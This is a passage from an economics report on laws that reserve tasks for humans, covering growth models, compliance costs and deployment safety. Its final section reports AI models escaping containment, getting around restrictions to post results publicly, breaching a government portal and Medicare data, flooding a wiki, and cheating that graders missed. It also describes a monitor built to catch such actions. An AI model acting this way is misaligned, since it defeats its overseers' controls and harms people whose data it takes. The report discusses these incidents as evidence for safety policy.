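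A simple case shows what this means for mandates. Set output before AI at 1, let *s* be the share of the economy that the law reserves, and let *A* be the multiple by which AI raises productivity everywhere else. With an elasticity of one half, and with every worker staying in the same task, output becomes

*Y* = 1 / ((1 − *s*)/*A* + *s*).

Output cannot exceed 1/*s* however large *A* grows, just as a required signature limits how fast an insurance claim can be processed. The table shows the effect of a legislature doubling the reserved share from 10 to 20 percent. The figures in the last column are for the case where workers can change tasks.

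| AI's productivity multiple, *A* | Output with 10% reserved | Output with 20% reserved | Loss if workers stay put | Loss if workers move freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.26 | 1.23 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.67 | 8% | 8% |
| 10 | 5.26 | 3.57 | 32% | 28% |
| 100 | 9.17 | 4.81 | 48% | 54% |

Doubling the share of tasks reserved for people reduces output by 3 percent when AI helps modestly and by about a third when AI is ten times as productive as people. Hulten's theorem understates the larger loss. It would put the loss in the *A* = 10 row at 9 percent of the original output, because AI would save 90 percent on another tenth of the economy. The weak-links formula puts it at about 170 percent of the original output. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the gain and the loss are both smaller. Output reaches 2.6 times its original level with the smaller reserved share and 2.0 times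 with the larger, so doubling the share reduces output by 25 percent.

These examples also assume that only the law holds AI back, but AI can't yet do most physical work. Mandates will reduce output by more as such other obstacles fall. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's shares of labour time can illustrate this if they are treated as shares of GDP. If AI made people ten times as productive at the desk work it can do and did nothing for other work, removing every restriction on that desk work would raise output from 1.57 to 1.67 times its level without AI, so the restrictions would reduce output by about 6 percent. If robots later brought the same tenfold gain to all other work, restrictions on the same 4.5 percent of labour time would reduce output by 29 percent.

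### Where the freed workers go

When AI takes over a task, the people who did it can move into reserved ones. If they move freely, and anyone can do the reserved work, the formula becomes

*Y* = 1 / ((1 − *s*)/√*A* + *s*)².

Output is higher for any given reserved share when workers can move. At *A* = 10, it reaches 6.8 with a tenth of the economy reserved and 4.9 with a fifth, compared with 5.3 and 3.6 when workers stay put. Doubling the reserved share from a tenth to a fifth therefore lowers output by 28% rather than 32%. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, also finds that bottlenecks are weaker when labour moves quickly, and its default setting lets people change tasks without friction.

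At very high values of *A*, enlarging the mandate cuts output by a larger percentage when people can move between tasks than when they cannot. Nearly everyone ends up in reserved tasks, so doubling the number of those tasks roughly halves the number of people in each. Output is still far higher than it would be without movement, at 28 rather than 9 under the smaller mandate and 13 rather than 5 under the larger one.

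The rules on who may fill the role therefore affect the whole economy. Many displaced office workers could become reviewers under Colorado's rules, but a law that accepts only physicians excludes most of them, and training more physicians takes years.

AI can also make people faster at the tasks they keep. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a 2026 essay, raises this and other objections to Jones and Tonetti's model. It argues that innovation will be drawn to bottlenecks because relieving them is profitable, whereas the model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks. Suppose better tools double people's productivity in reserved tasks while *A* is 10 and workers stay where they are. Doubling the reserved share then reduces output by 22 percent instead of 32. Such gains are possible when a mandate lets the reviewer use AI, but Colorado forgoes them by banning AI in the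 review to keep it independent.

### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti also estimated what the United States would have lost if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Machines continue to improve in this scenario, but they can do only the tasks that machines already did in that year. The calculation starts from the equation

productivity growth = *b* + *k* × *g*,

where *b* is growth from people getting better at their tasks and from other sources, *k* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *g* is how much faster machines improve than people. For American private business since 1950, *b* is about −0.1 percent a year, *k* averages 0.35 and *g* is 3.6 percentage points, which gives the actual growth of about 1.2 percent.

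Without new automation, *k* would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, because the fixed set of tasks done by machines would have kept getting cheaper while spending shifted to everything else. At least 87 percent of the productivity growth would not have happened. After 73 years, output per unit of labour and capital would have been about half its actual level.

The figure depends heavily on its assumptions. At an elasticity of 0.1, the loss falls to 57 percent. Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's research tool to determine when each task was automated. If tasks were automated at half the speed it reported, the lowest value of *g* consistent with the data drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the method could no longer show that a freeze would have done much harm. The scenario also assumes the pace of invention would have stayed the same, although inventors would probably have put less effort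 into machines that nobody could use for new tasks.

No legislature has proposed anything close to a freeze on all automation, so 87 percent is not a forecast of what mandates will cost. But the history shows that most of the loss comes from tasks machines would have taken over later, which a count of what AI can do in the year a law passes leaves out.

In the same model, if 5 percent of tasks were reserved for people forever and infinitely productive machines did the rest, output would be about 3.6 times as high as before, at an elasticity of 0.3. With 10 percent reserved, it would be 2.7 times as high. In both cases, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year.

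When that limit would begin to matter is very uncertain. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, then for the next 75 years an economy that keeps 3 percent of its tasks human forever grows almost exactly like one that automates everything. But if machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, full automation leads to explosive growth before 2060, and keeping a few tasks permanently human prevents it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) explains that when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the last ones to be automated are worth substantially more than the earlier ones. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly expects the large gains to come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

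### Slow adoption and customers who want a person

Reserving tasks for people causes all these losses only if businesses would otherwise use AI for those tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that it has had little effect on national productivity so far. Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson sees AI already raising productivity. He put US productivity growth in 2025 at around 2.7 percent, nearly double the average of the past decade, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. He argues that major technologies first lower measured productivity, while companies reorganise and retrain, and raise it only later. If he is right, today's statistics understate how much output mandates will forgo.

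Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite an Anthropic study which found that language models could in theory help with 94 percent of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but that actual use of Claude covered only 33 percent. Mandates can explain little of that gap, because the law reserves few of these tasks for people. In a German survey that Misch and colleagues cite, however, firms named regulation as the most important barrier to adopting AI. They may have had privacy law in mind as much as rules requiring a person to do the work.

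Some jobs will also stay human because customers want a person to do them. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh call these "nostalgic jobs". If families would pay for a human kindergarten teacher anyway, a law that requires one reduces output by almost nothing. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expect such preferences to fade within a few years if machines are much cheaper, and the law would then start to constrain families' choices. They estimate that tasks that inherently need a person, such as giving sworn testimony, take up just 0.1 percent of labour time.

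### Output is not welfare

GDP is a poor measure of some of the harms mandates can do. If free software gave good medical advice to people who have no doctor, their health would improve but GDP might barely change. Every crash a driverless car avoids means less paid work for repair shops and hospitals. National accounts also value much of what government does by its cost, so an official who approves every file without reading it adds a full salary to measured output.

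GDP also leaves out some harms that mandates may prevent. Acemoglu warned that some uses of AI could have negative social value even though they count as output. *Artificial intelligence*, a literature review by New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, finds that growth and welfare may diverge if the gains are unevenly shared or growth brings social harms. None of the estimates so far includes the cost of a catastrophe.

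In weak-links models, the tasks that hold back output also keep wages up, so workers might well prefer a smaller economy in which their work is still needed. In Jones and Tonetti's model, all income eventually goes to the owners of capital if machines do every task. If some tasks stay human forever, capital's share falls towards zero, because machine work becomes almost free while human work stays scarce. Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth* (2025) lists a scenario by Korinek and Suh in which wages fall by about 85 percent once automation passes a critical point.

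Taxes could in principle do more for workers than a mandate. In the example with *A* = 10, reserving a fifth of the economy limits output to 3.6, whereas reserving nothing allows 10. Suppose workers would receive all of the 3.6 under the mandate and no wages without it. A tax that collected more than 36 percent of the output of 10 and paid it to them would still leave them richer. Much depends on whether the tax would discourage investment, and on whether a government that no longer needed people's work would keep paying them, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

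*The Division of Understanding* (2026) gives a formal example in which reserving certain work for people raises welfare, even though firms would automate it. People in jobs with broad responsibilities learn things that help them understand public policy and hold a government to account. If AI saves slightly more labour in broad jobs than in narrow ones, firms will automate the broad jobs first. Each firm gains very little from this, but the public's understanding falls substantially. The theorem shows that this can happen but does not measure how often it does. The mandate it supports is unusual because it protects managers and generalists rather than people in narrow jobs, such as checking one type of file.

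### Data that would narrow the range

The supply of AI is easier to measure than the amount of work that laws reserve for people. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US output of AI services, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. No comparable series tracks the hours of work reserved this way.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's classification costs under $100 to run, so researchers could repeat it every year, this time asking whether the law lets software complete each task with no person involved. For tasks where the law requires a person, researchers could ask employers whether they would delegate the work to software if allowed, and how many minutes the required person now spends on each case.

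Evidence from a rule change would be even more valuable. Many lenders and employers in Colorado also operate in neighbouring states. Comparing the same company's output per worker in Colorado and in those states, before and after Colorado's new duties take effect, would help separate the effect of the law from that of slow adoption.

If reserved tasks were becoming weak links, reviewers' wages and queues for review should grow faster than those for similar work that the law leaves open to AI, and reviewers should account for a rising share of the cost of each case. If none of that happened while AI kept improving, the losses would probably be closer to the small estimates from Hulten's theorem than to the large ones from the weak-links formula.

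## Compliance costs and market concentration

Firms under a mandate forgo the work that software could have done and also pay for lawyers, records and reviewers. These costs can determine which firms stay in business. The effect depends largely on whether a firm pays once for a whole system or again with every decision.

### Fixed costs and costs per decision

If a law costs a firm a fixed amount *F* a year and a further amount *v* for each decision, a firm that makes *n* decisions a year pays

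*F*/*n* + *v*

per decision. Suppose legal advice, record-keeping and a compliance officer cost every lender $300,000 a year. A lender with 10,000 loan applications pays $30 for each of them, while a lender with a million pays 30 cents. The small lender must charge more or earn less, and it may give up.

Suppose the law instead makes a person spend six minutes on every application, at $50 an hour. Both lenders pay $5 per application, but the large one needs 100,000 hours of work a year, or about 55 full-time reviewers. But if the small lender's staff already read every application, at a cost of $20 each, the rule adds nothing to its costs. If the large lender's software handled applications for $2 each, its cost rises to $7, and its advantage over the small lender shrinks from $18 to $13 per application.

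Fixed costs and costs per decision also affect customers differently. Costs per decision tend to raise prices across the market, because every automated lender pays the reviewer again for each extra loan. Fixed costs tend to leave fewer firms instead, since a large lender has no reason to raise its prices when a small rival's legal bill goes up. A large company may even welcome a rule with heavy fixed costs, much as Stigler expected established firms to prefer barriers to entry.

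### What AB 1018 would have cost California

California's AB 1018 covered software that makes or helps make important decisions about people, such as those in hiring, housing, lending and health care. Organisations using such software would have had to notify the people affected and let them correct their data and appeal. The Assembly passed the bill in June 2025 by 50 votes to 16. That September its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, held it over for more talks with Governor Newsom and more than 70 opponents (CalMatters, 2025).

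The bill never reached a recorded vote on the Senate floor. CalMatters' *AB 1018* lists its last action as an order to a third reading on 30 August 2026. The session ended the next day, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). Because this was the second year of a two-year session (Alajaji, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, 2026), the bill appears to have lapsed.

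Its cost estimates are still useful because few bills of this kind have such detailed ones. The courts' figure below comes from the Judicial Council of California's *Senate Floor Alert*. The other figures come from *AB 1018*, a September 2025 report to senators by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses.

| Public body | Estimated cost | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| State Controller's Office | About $1.4 million a year for two years, then $761,000 a year | Seven temporary staff, then four permanent staff |
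| UC Health, the University of California's health system | $42 million once and about $24 million a year | Audits, administration, training and changes to systems |
| Health and Human Services, 12 departments | Low millions to low tens of millions a year | Legal and security staff, oversight, IT and appeals |
| State Water Board | Millions a year | Evaluations, audits, notices and appeals |
| Courts | $200–300 million a year | All of the bill's requirements |

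According to the Senate report, the cost could be hundreds of millions of dollars a year for state agencies combined and a similar amount for local agencies.

The cost in the Controller's estimate is almost entirely fixed. Four permanent staff, at a total of $761,000 a year, would cost about $76 per decision in an agency that made 10,000 decisions a year and about 76 cents in one that made a million. The office added, though, that staffing could vary with the scale and complexity of its systems.

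Mortgage lending offers the best example of a cost per decision. A coalition of financial firms told the Senate that appeals would require a person to assess the borrower, a kind of manual underwriting the industry has not regularly used for nearly three decades. Suppose a manual assessment takes three hours at $60 an hour, and one application in fifty leads to an appeal. A lender with 1,000 applications a year would spend $3,600 on appeals and one with 100,000 would spend $360,000, which is $3.60 per application for both. However, a small lender that still had an experienced underwriter could start at once, while a fully automated lender would first have to rebuild that skill.

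These official figures are rough, and some come from opponents of the bill, the University of California and the Judicial Council. The totals also depended on what counted as an automated decision system. The prison department reported using none but listed several risk assessment tools that might qualify, including COMPAS. The Water Board feared that Excel workbooks would count. The last version of the text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1018*, excludes spreadsheets and no longer lists criminal justice among the decisions it covers.

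The Judicial Council said the courts might stop using the tools if they received no money to comply, and estimated that this would create $120 million to over $200 million a year in extra work. That would probably still be cheaper than complying, but the public would lose whatever the tools were achieving. MyCitations, for example, lets low-income drivers apply online to have their traffic fines reduced, and thousands of them would have had to go to court instead. Any organisation can drop a tool instead of complying, which limits what it will spend on compliance, and an estimate that assumes everyone complies will miss this.

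None of the public bodies priced human review separately, so none of these totals measures the cost of keeping a human in the loop. UC Health's list does not mention reviewers, and Health and Human Services said its costs would depend on appeals processes that nobody had designed yet.

By August 2026 the totals were also out of date. OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), from a business council in Orange County, reports that new amendments had removed the detailed impact assessments and third-party audits and tied several duties to decisions that went against the person. The council and the state's chamber of commerce still opposed the bill. A floor alert the chamber led, CalChamber (2026), listed notices, correction and appeal processes, new IT and training among the remaining costs. The amendments had cut much of the paperwork but kept the appeal process, the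 part most like a human-role mandate.

### Pricing a bill with language models

Private firms had published no comparable figures, so Will Rinehart, who writes for AEI, used estimates from AI models in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025). He gave Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the bill's July 2025 text. Each model estimated how many hours a year a developer and a user of one automated system would need to comply, and chose an hourly wage. Rinehart multiplied the hours by the wage and added up the costs over ten years, discounted to present value. Most of the results fell between $2 million and $6 million per firm. The lowest was $620,000, for a firm using a system, and the highest was $8.3 million, for a developer.

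Part of the spread comes from the different wages the models used. Gemini used $150–250 an hour and Claude about $85–110. Grok listed a staff mix that works out to about $80 an hour but used $65–70 in its calculation, an inconsistency Rinehart points out.

The totals are also hard to reconcile with the annual costs. Claude's highest first-year figure for a developer was $132,000, but a total of $8.3 million over ten years averages at least $830,000 a year. Third-party audits from 2030 would have raised the later costs, but Rinehart describes them as nearly doubling Claude's annual figure, which is too little to explain the difference.

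Rinehart had earlier tested the approach by comparing models' answers with existing estimates for other rules. The models' answers were usually close to those estimates for first-year costs but much higher for later years. Rinehart took this as a sign that the existing estimates were too low. The models' estimates could equally be too high, which would affect nine of the ten years in the California totals. Only records of what firms actually spent could settle this.

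Agreement between models wouldn't show that their estimates are accurate, since the models were trained on much of the same text. A model can usefully list the tasks a bill creates, but it can't determine how long a particular bank's staff take to do them. In the weakest step, Rinehart multiplies the estimates by the number of affected businesses to reach economy-wide totals in the billions or low trillions of dollars. He calls these totals rough and says they are sure to exceed the actual impact.

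The article presents its results as the cost of "mandating human oversight", but most of the developer duties it lists are assessments, documents and audits. It also lists a right to opt out in favour of a human decision. That could be the most expensive duty, but TechNet (2025), a technology trade group that opposed the bill, said in an August coalition letter that legislators had recently deleted it. A single total for each firm also cannot show how costs would grow with the number of decisions. A firm with 200,000 appeals a year would need far more reviewers than a firm with 200.

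UC Health's estimate suggests that compliance costs depend heavily on an organization's size. UC Health would spend about $282 million over ten years, before discounting, which is at least 47 times Rinehart's typical range. Both estimates could be right if UC Health runs dozens of covered systems.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

European estimates separate the cost of human oversight from other compliance costs. A 2021 study for the European Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that meeting the requirements for a high-risk AI system that cost €170,000 to develop would cost up to €29,277 a year. This included €7,764 for human oversight, or about a quarter of the total, and €10,733 for accuracy and robustness. In its own summary, the Commission estimated that human oversight would cost an organisation using such a system €5,000–8,000 a year.

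The Commission's figure of €8,000 is small for a cost that can grow with every decision. At €40 an hour, it buys 200 hours, enough for a reviewer who spends five minutes on each case to handle 2,400 cases. A lender with 100,000 applications would need more than 8,000 hours of review, at a cost of about €333,000. The Commission's figure is plausible if a person only monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, which is closer to what Article 14 requires. It would be far too low if the law required a person to approve every case.

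For a small developer, the larger burden is a quality management system, the written procedures a company uses to control how it designs and tests its product. The study estimated that a company without one would spend €193,000–330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. This is a fixed cost for the whole company. If a company with a single high-risk system paid all these expenses itself, human oversight would be about 8 percent of its yearly bill once the quality system was running.

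The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the study in 2021 to argue that the Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years, and that a small business using one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. The €400,000 figure matches the study's upper estimate for setting up a quality management system and maintaining it for a year. Renda and two colleagues replied that the critics had applied the costs too widely, because the costs fall only on high-risk systems and are lower for companies that already do some of the compliance work.

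In November 2025 the Commission said that its package of changes to digital rules, including the AI Act, would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. This newer figure is less helpful here because it also covers privacy and data law. Nobody can check these forecasts against real spending yet, because the duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027.

### What happened to competition under the GDPR

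Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for advertising, audience measurement and similar services before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Within a week, websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. The websites were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent.

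The researchers measured concentration by squaring each vendor's market share and adding up the results. If ten vendors each have a tenth of the market, the index is 0.10. If one of them takes over all of another's customers, the index rises 20 percent, to 0.12, so the 17 percent rise they found is substantial. Most of that rise came from vendors that handle personal data, and Google and Facebook gained share.

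By the end of 2018 the overall increase had disappeared, but the increase among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely, persisted. The study compares the same websites over time, and the initial change came so suddenly in the week of the deadline that it is hard to attribute to anything but the law. The later recovery is harder to explain. Websites may have learned that the law allowed more than they had feared, or decided that regulators were unlikely to punish them.

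Websites dropped the small vendors, perhaps because well-known vendors seemed safer when a website could share the blame for a breach. Higher compliance costs were not necessarily the reason. Similarly, a hospital that must show its staff can understand and override an AI system may buy from a large supplier with extensive documentation, even if a small supplier's product is better. A rule that clearly states what suppliers must provide would reduce the large supplier's advantage.

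Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the GDPR led about a third of them to leave. Half as many new apps appeared in the following quarters. They estimated, using a model of which apps people use and when developers find it worthwhile to launch one, that in the long run the law reduces the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third, before counting any gain in privacy.

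The size of that loss depends on whether developers can predict which apps will succeed. Suppose one new app in a thousand becomes a hit, and the law cuts launches from 100,000 to 50,000. If developers can't predict success, users lose 50 hits. If they can, they drop only the apps that few people would have used, and users lose very little. Success is hard to predict, so the loss could be large, but the one-third figure is a model estimate, not a direct count. The fall in the number of apps was observed, although a comparison over time could also reflect other changes, such as an app store's efforts to remove poor apps.

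Both studies support the concern that fixed costs and legal uncertainty favour established firms, but they are weaker evidence on human review. The GDPR's human-role mandate, Article 22, is a small part of the law, and neither study isolates its effect. Most apps and web vendors had to deal with consent and data handling, but few would have needed to hire someone to review decisions. Many apps also earn almost nothing, so even a small expense can make a developer give up, while a company that sells hiring software to banks can bear more. The findings therefore apply mainly to the records, notices and documentation that come with human-role mandates.

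### Protecting small firms

Legislators can exempt small firms, and business groups in California complained that AB 1018 was not limited to larger ones. An exemption makes most sense for fixed costs. Colorado's original AI act of 2024 took roughly this approach. It excused many organisations with fewer than 50 employees from risk management programmes and impact assessments, but still required them to offer an appeal with human review where feasible. A wrongful rejection by a small landlord harms an applicant as much as one by a large landlord, and reviewing an appeal costs the small landlord little more.

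The EU AI Act also eases the fixed costs for small companies, with simpler documentation and lower maximum fines, but it does not exempt them from human oversight. Size limits can discourage growth, however. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that French firms cluster just below 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules start to apply. An AI law with a sharp limit could likewise deter a small firm from growing into a serious competitor. Phasing in the duties as firms grow would weaken that effect.

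Shared compliance tools can turn a fixed cost into something closer to a cost per use. If a hundred small lenders split a $300,000 system for notices, records and appeals, each pays $3,000. They could also share reviewers. A lender that needs 60 hours of review a year cannot sensibly hire and train someone, but thirty such lenders together have enough work for one full-time reviewer. Sharing doesn't reduce the time each case takes, and if every lender uses the same tool, a fault in it will affect all their customers.

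Defenders of regulation also point out that AI markets would concentrate anyway. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016, and that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Even Rinehart's highest compliance estimate, $8.3 million over ten years, is less than 1 percent of that amount. For companies that build the leading models, computing costs are a far bigger barrier than any human-role mandate.

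The point is much weaker for companies that build on those models. A start-up can rent a leading model and sell a tool for screening tenants or checking insurance claims. It pays for computing mostly by the decision, and legal compliance may be among its largest fixed costs. If it earns $500,000 a year, compliance would take about an eighth of its revenue even at Gemini's low estimate of $620,000 over ten years. Human-role mandates mostly govern this part of the market, where many small firms could otherwise compete.

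## Does restricting deployment slow learning about safety?

Mandates can cost firms money and also limit what firms learn about faults in their AI systems. Developers discover some faults only after people start using a system, so a law that limits its use to protect people may delay the discovery and repair of dangerous faults.

In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request could have meant either a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking first or making a backup, and only the user's complaint revealed the mistake. Sheahan, a researcher at OpenAI, used AI models to search past conversations for signs that users were growing upset. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of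 OpenAI's rules for its models.

### Iterative deployment and its critics

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's policy of releasing gradually more capable systems and learning from each one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AI to become powerful in a single leap, so it treated early systems with great caution and at first withheld its GPT-2 model. It now expects a series of steps, in which experience with the current system helps make the next one safe. If progress is gradual, the company writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Releases also give the public time to adapt.

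OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might test it in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release only what the model had helped make, instead of releasing the model widely.

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the document pushes the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Evidence from use arrives after release, so a developer that waits for proof of danger before holding a model back may get it too late. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, praised the company's openness but disagreed strongly with several of its key assumptions. The assumption of gradual progress matters most, because experience with one model cannot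 reveal a danger that only its successor poses.

### How much use it takes to demonstrate safety

Suppose each case has the same small probability *p* of failure. The chance of *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any *p* that would make this chance less than 5 percent. That leaves failure rates below about

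3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 cases without a failure, for example, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. Crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. A company would have to drive its automated cars about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they were no deadlier. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

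That figure assumes no deaths. With one death, the same standard would require about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show an injury rate as low as that of human drivers.

Only a large service can drive hundreds of millions of miles in a reasonable time. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo's service would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone, and that they needed other methods as well as regulations that could change with the technology.

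The 3/*n* rule is hard to apply when software changes often. In a mailing-list exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini points out that this kind of inference assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A company that updates its cars every month never collects 275 million miles on one version. It must argue that miles driven on earlier versions still count, which is harder after a major change. A hospital has the same problem when it replaces one language model with another.

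Use can also improve a system. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios from a model that assumes this. Cars introduced in 2020, when they were 10 percent safer than human drivers, would save 1.1 million lives by 2070. Nearly perfect cars introduced in 2040 would save 580,000. The difference reflects the twenty-year head start as well as learning.

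Faster deployment finds rare faults sooner, but it can expose more people to faults that take time to show. Suppose a medical AI system injures one patient in 10,000. It must treat about 30,000 patients for a 95 percent chance of at least one injury, which takes 30 months at 1,000 patients a month and three months at 10,000. Either way, it injures about three patients on average. But if each injury takes six months to appear, the slow programme treats another 6,000 patients during the wait and injures fewer than one more on average, while the fast programme treats another 60,000 and injures about six more.

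### Bans and required review

A ban cuts off evidence only where it applies. If Minneapolis had driven Waymo out, the company would have kept learning about left turns and pedestrians in other cities, but it would have lost a good place to learn about snow. A ban in one state can even help researchers by letting them compare that state with others that have no ban. The loss of evidence becomes serious when every place with similar conditions has the same ban.

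Requiring human review leaves the system running and can add to the evidence about its safety. Whenever the reviewer disagrees with the software, the developer gets a case worth examining. Kalra and Paddock describe this process in automated cars with a trained driver on board. The driver takes over when something seems about to go wrong. Engineers later work out what the car would have done and whether it would have crashed, so they learn from the near miss without anyone getting hurt.

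A disagreement does not show who was right, though. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied made predictions worse by overriding the algorithm, so software trained on their overrides would have repeated their mistakes. Someone has to establish the correct answer, and an override can make that impossible. If a judge detains a defendant the algorithm would have released, no one can see how the defendant would have behaved while free.

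Reviewers who approve everything do more damage, because their records look like evidence of safety. If a reviewer notices a share *c* of the system's errors, *n* approvals without a correction show only that the error rate is below about

3/(*c* × *n*).

For 3,000 approvals, the limit is 0.1 percent if the reviewer catches every error and 1 percent if the reviewer catches one in ten. If the reviewer never opens the files, the approvals provide no evidence, and a regulator who relaxed a mandate because of them would be relying on checks that never took place. Planting known errors in the files would give an estimate of *c*.

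### OpenAI's incidents and pauses in 2026

OpenAI's experience in 2026 provides a test of iterative deployment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that could work on a problem for long periods. Staff tried it in limited, monitored use and saw failures that the company's tests had missed. In one case, staff had told the model to share its results only inside the company, but it got around its restrictions and posted the results on a public website.

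OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, since steps that look harmless individually can combine into something nobody would approve. The monitor can stop the work and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue. The company then replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor.

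This is good evidence that using a system reveals its faults, but weaker evidence against human-role mandates. A few monitored users inside the company were enough to find the faults, and such laws rarely restrict a developer's internal testing. Part of the fix was also to give a person the final say when the monitor raised an alarm. Wide release is more useful for finding rare failures, like those Sheahan looked for across millions of conversations.

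Mowshowitz welcomed the pause and the disclosure but argued that developers now expect their models to misbehave and respond only when the misbehavior interferes with their planned uses. Better monitoring can catch more bad actions without removing the model's tendency to attempt them. On this view, a developer may learn to contain one model without learning to make the next one trustworthy.

More serious incidents followed. On 18 August, OpenAI paused frontier training (the training of its most advanced models) and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to early signs that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might have critical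 cyber capabilities. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that another research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI was often slow to learn about misbehavior by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. By mid-October it had published 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The automated grader that scored the model's work did not consistently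 mark this as wrong. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, warns that when a grader misses successful cheating, it still rewards the model, so training makes the cheating more likely. In such a case, more use makes the system worse until someone notices.

Developers can learn from each other's failures only if they hear about them, and sometimes outsiders notice a failure first. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a little-used German website for software developers and reconstructed the episode from the site's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not made the episode public and promised rules for disclosing such behaviour.

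The people harmed may also have no part in the experiment. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Unlike a patient who agrees to try a new tool in exchange for faster care, the people whose data was behind that portal had not been offered a choice.

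By the end of September, OpenAI wanted more safety evidence in advance. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company still favours learning from use, but no longer treats it as sufficient.

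### Economic models of learning and adoption

Economists disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to speed up or slow down deployment, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), society learns about a possible disaster as time passes, however little it uses the technology. Some industries that have adopted the technology cannot switch back if the disaster comes. Waiting therefore lets society learn more before industries adopt a technology that some may be unable to abandon.

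In their main example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology will lead to a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. If it happens, half of the industries that have adopted the technology cannot abandon it. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the estimated risk from 20 to about 8 percent. The best policy spreads adoption over about 40 years if the technology lets output grow by 2.6 percent a year, and over almost 60 years if it lets output grow by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage.

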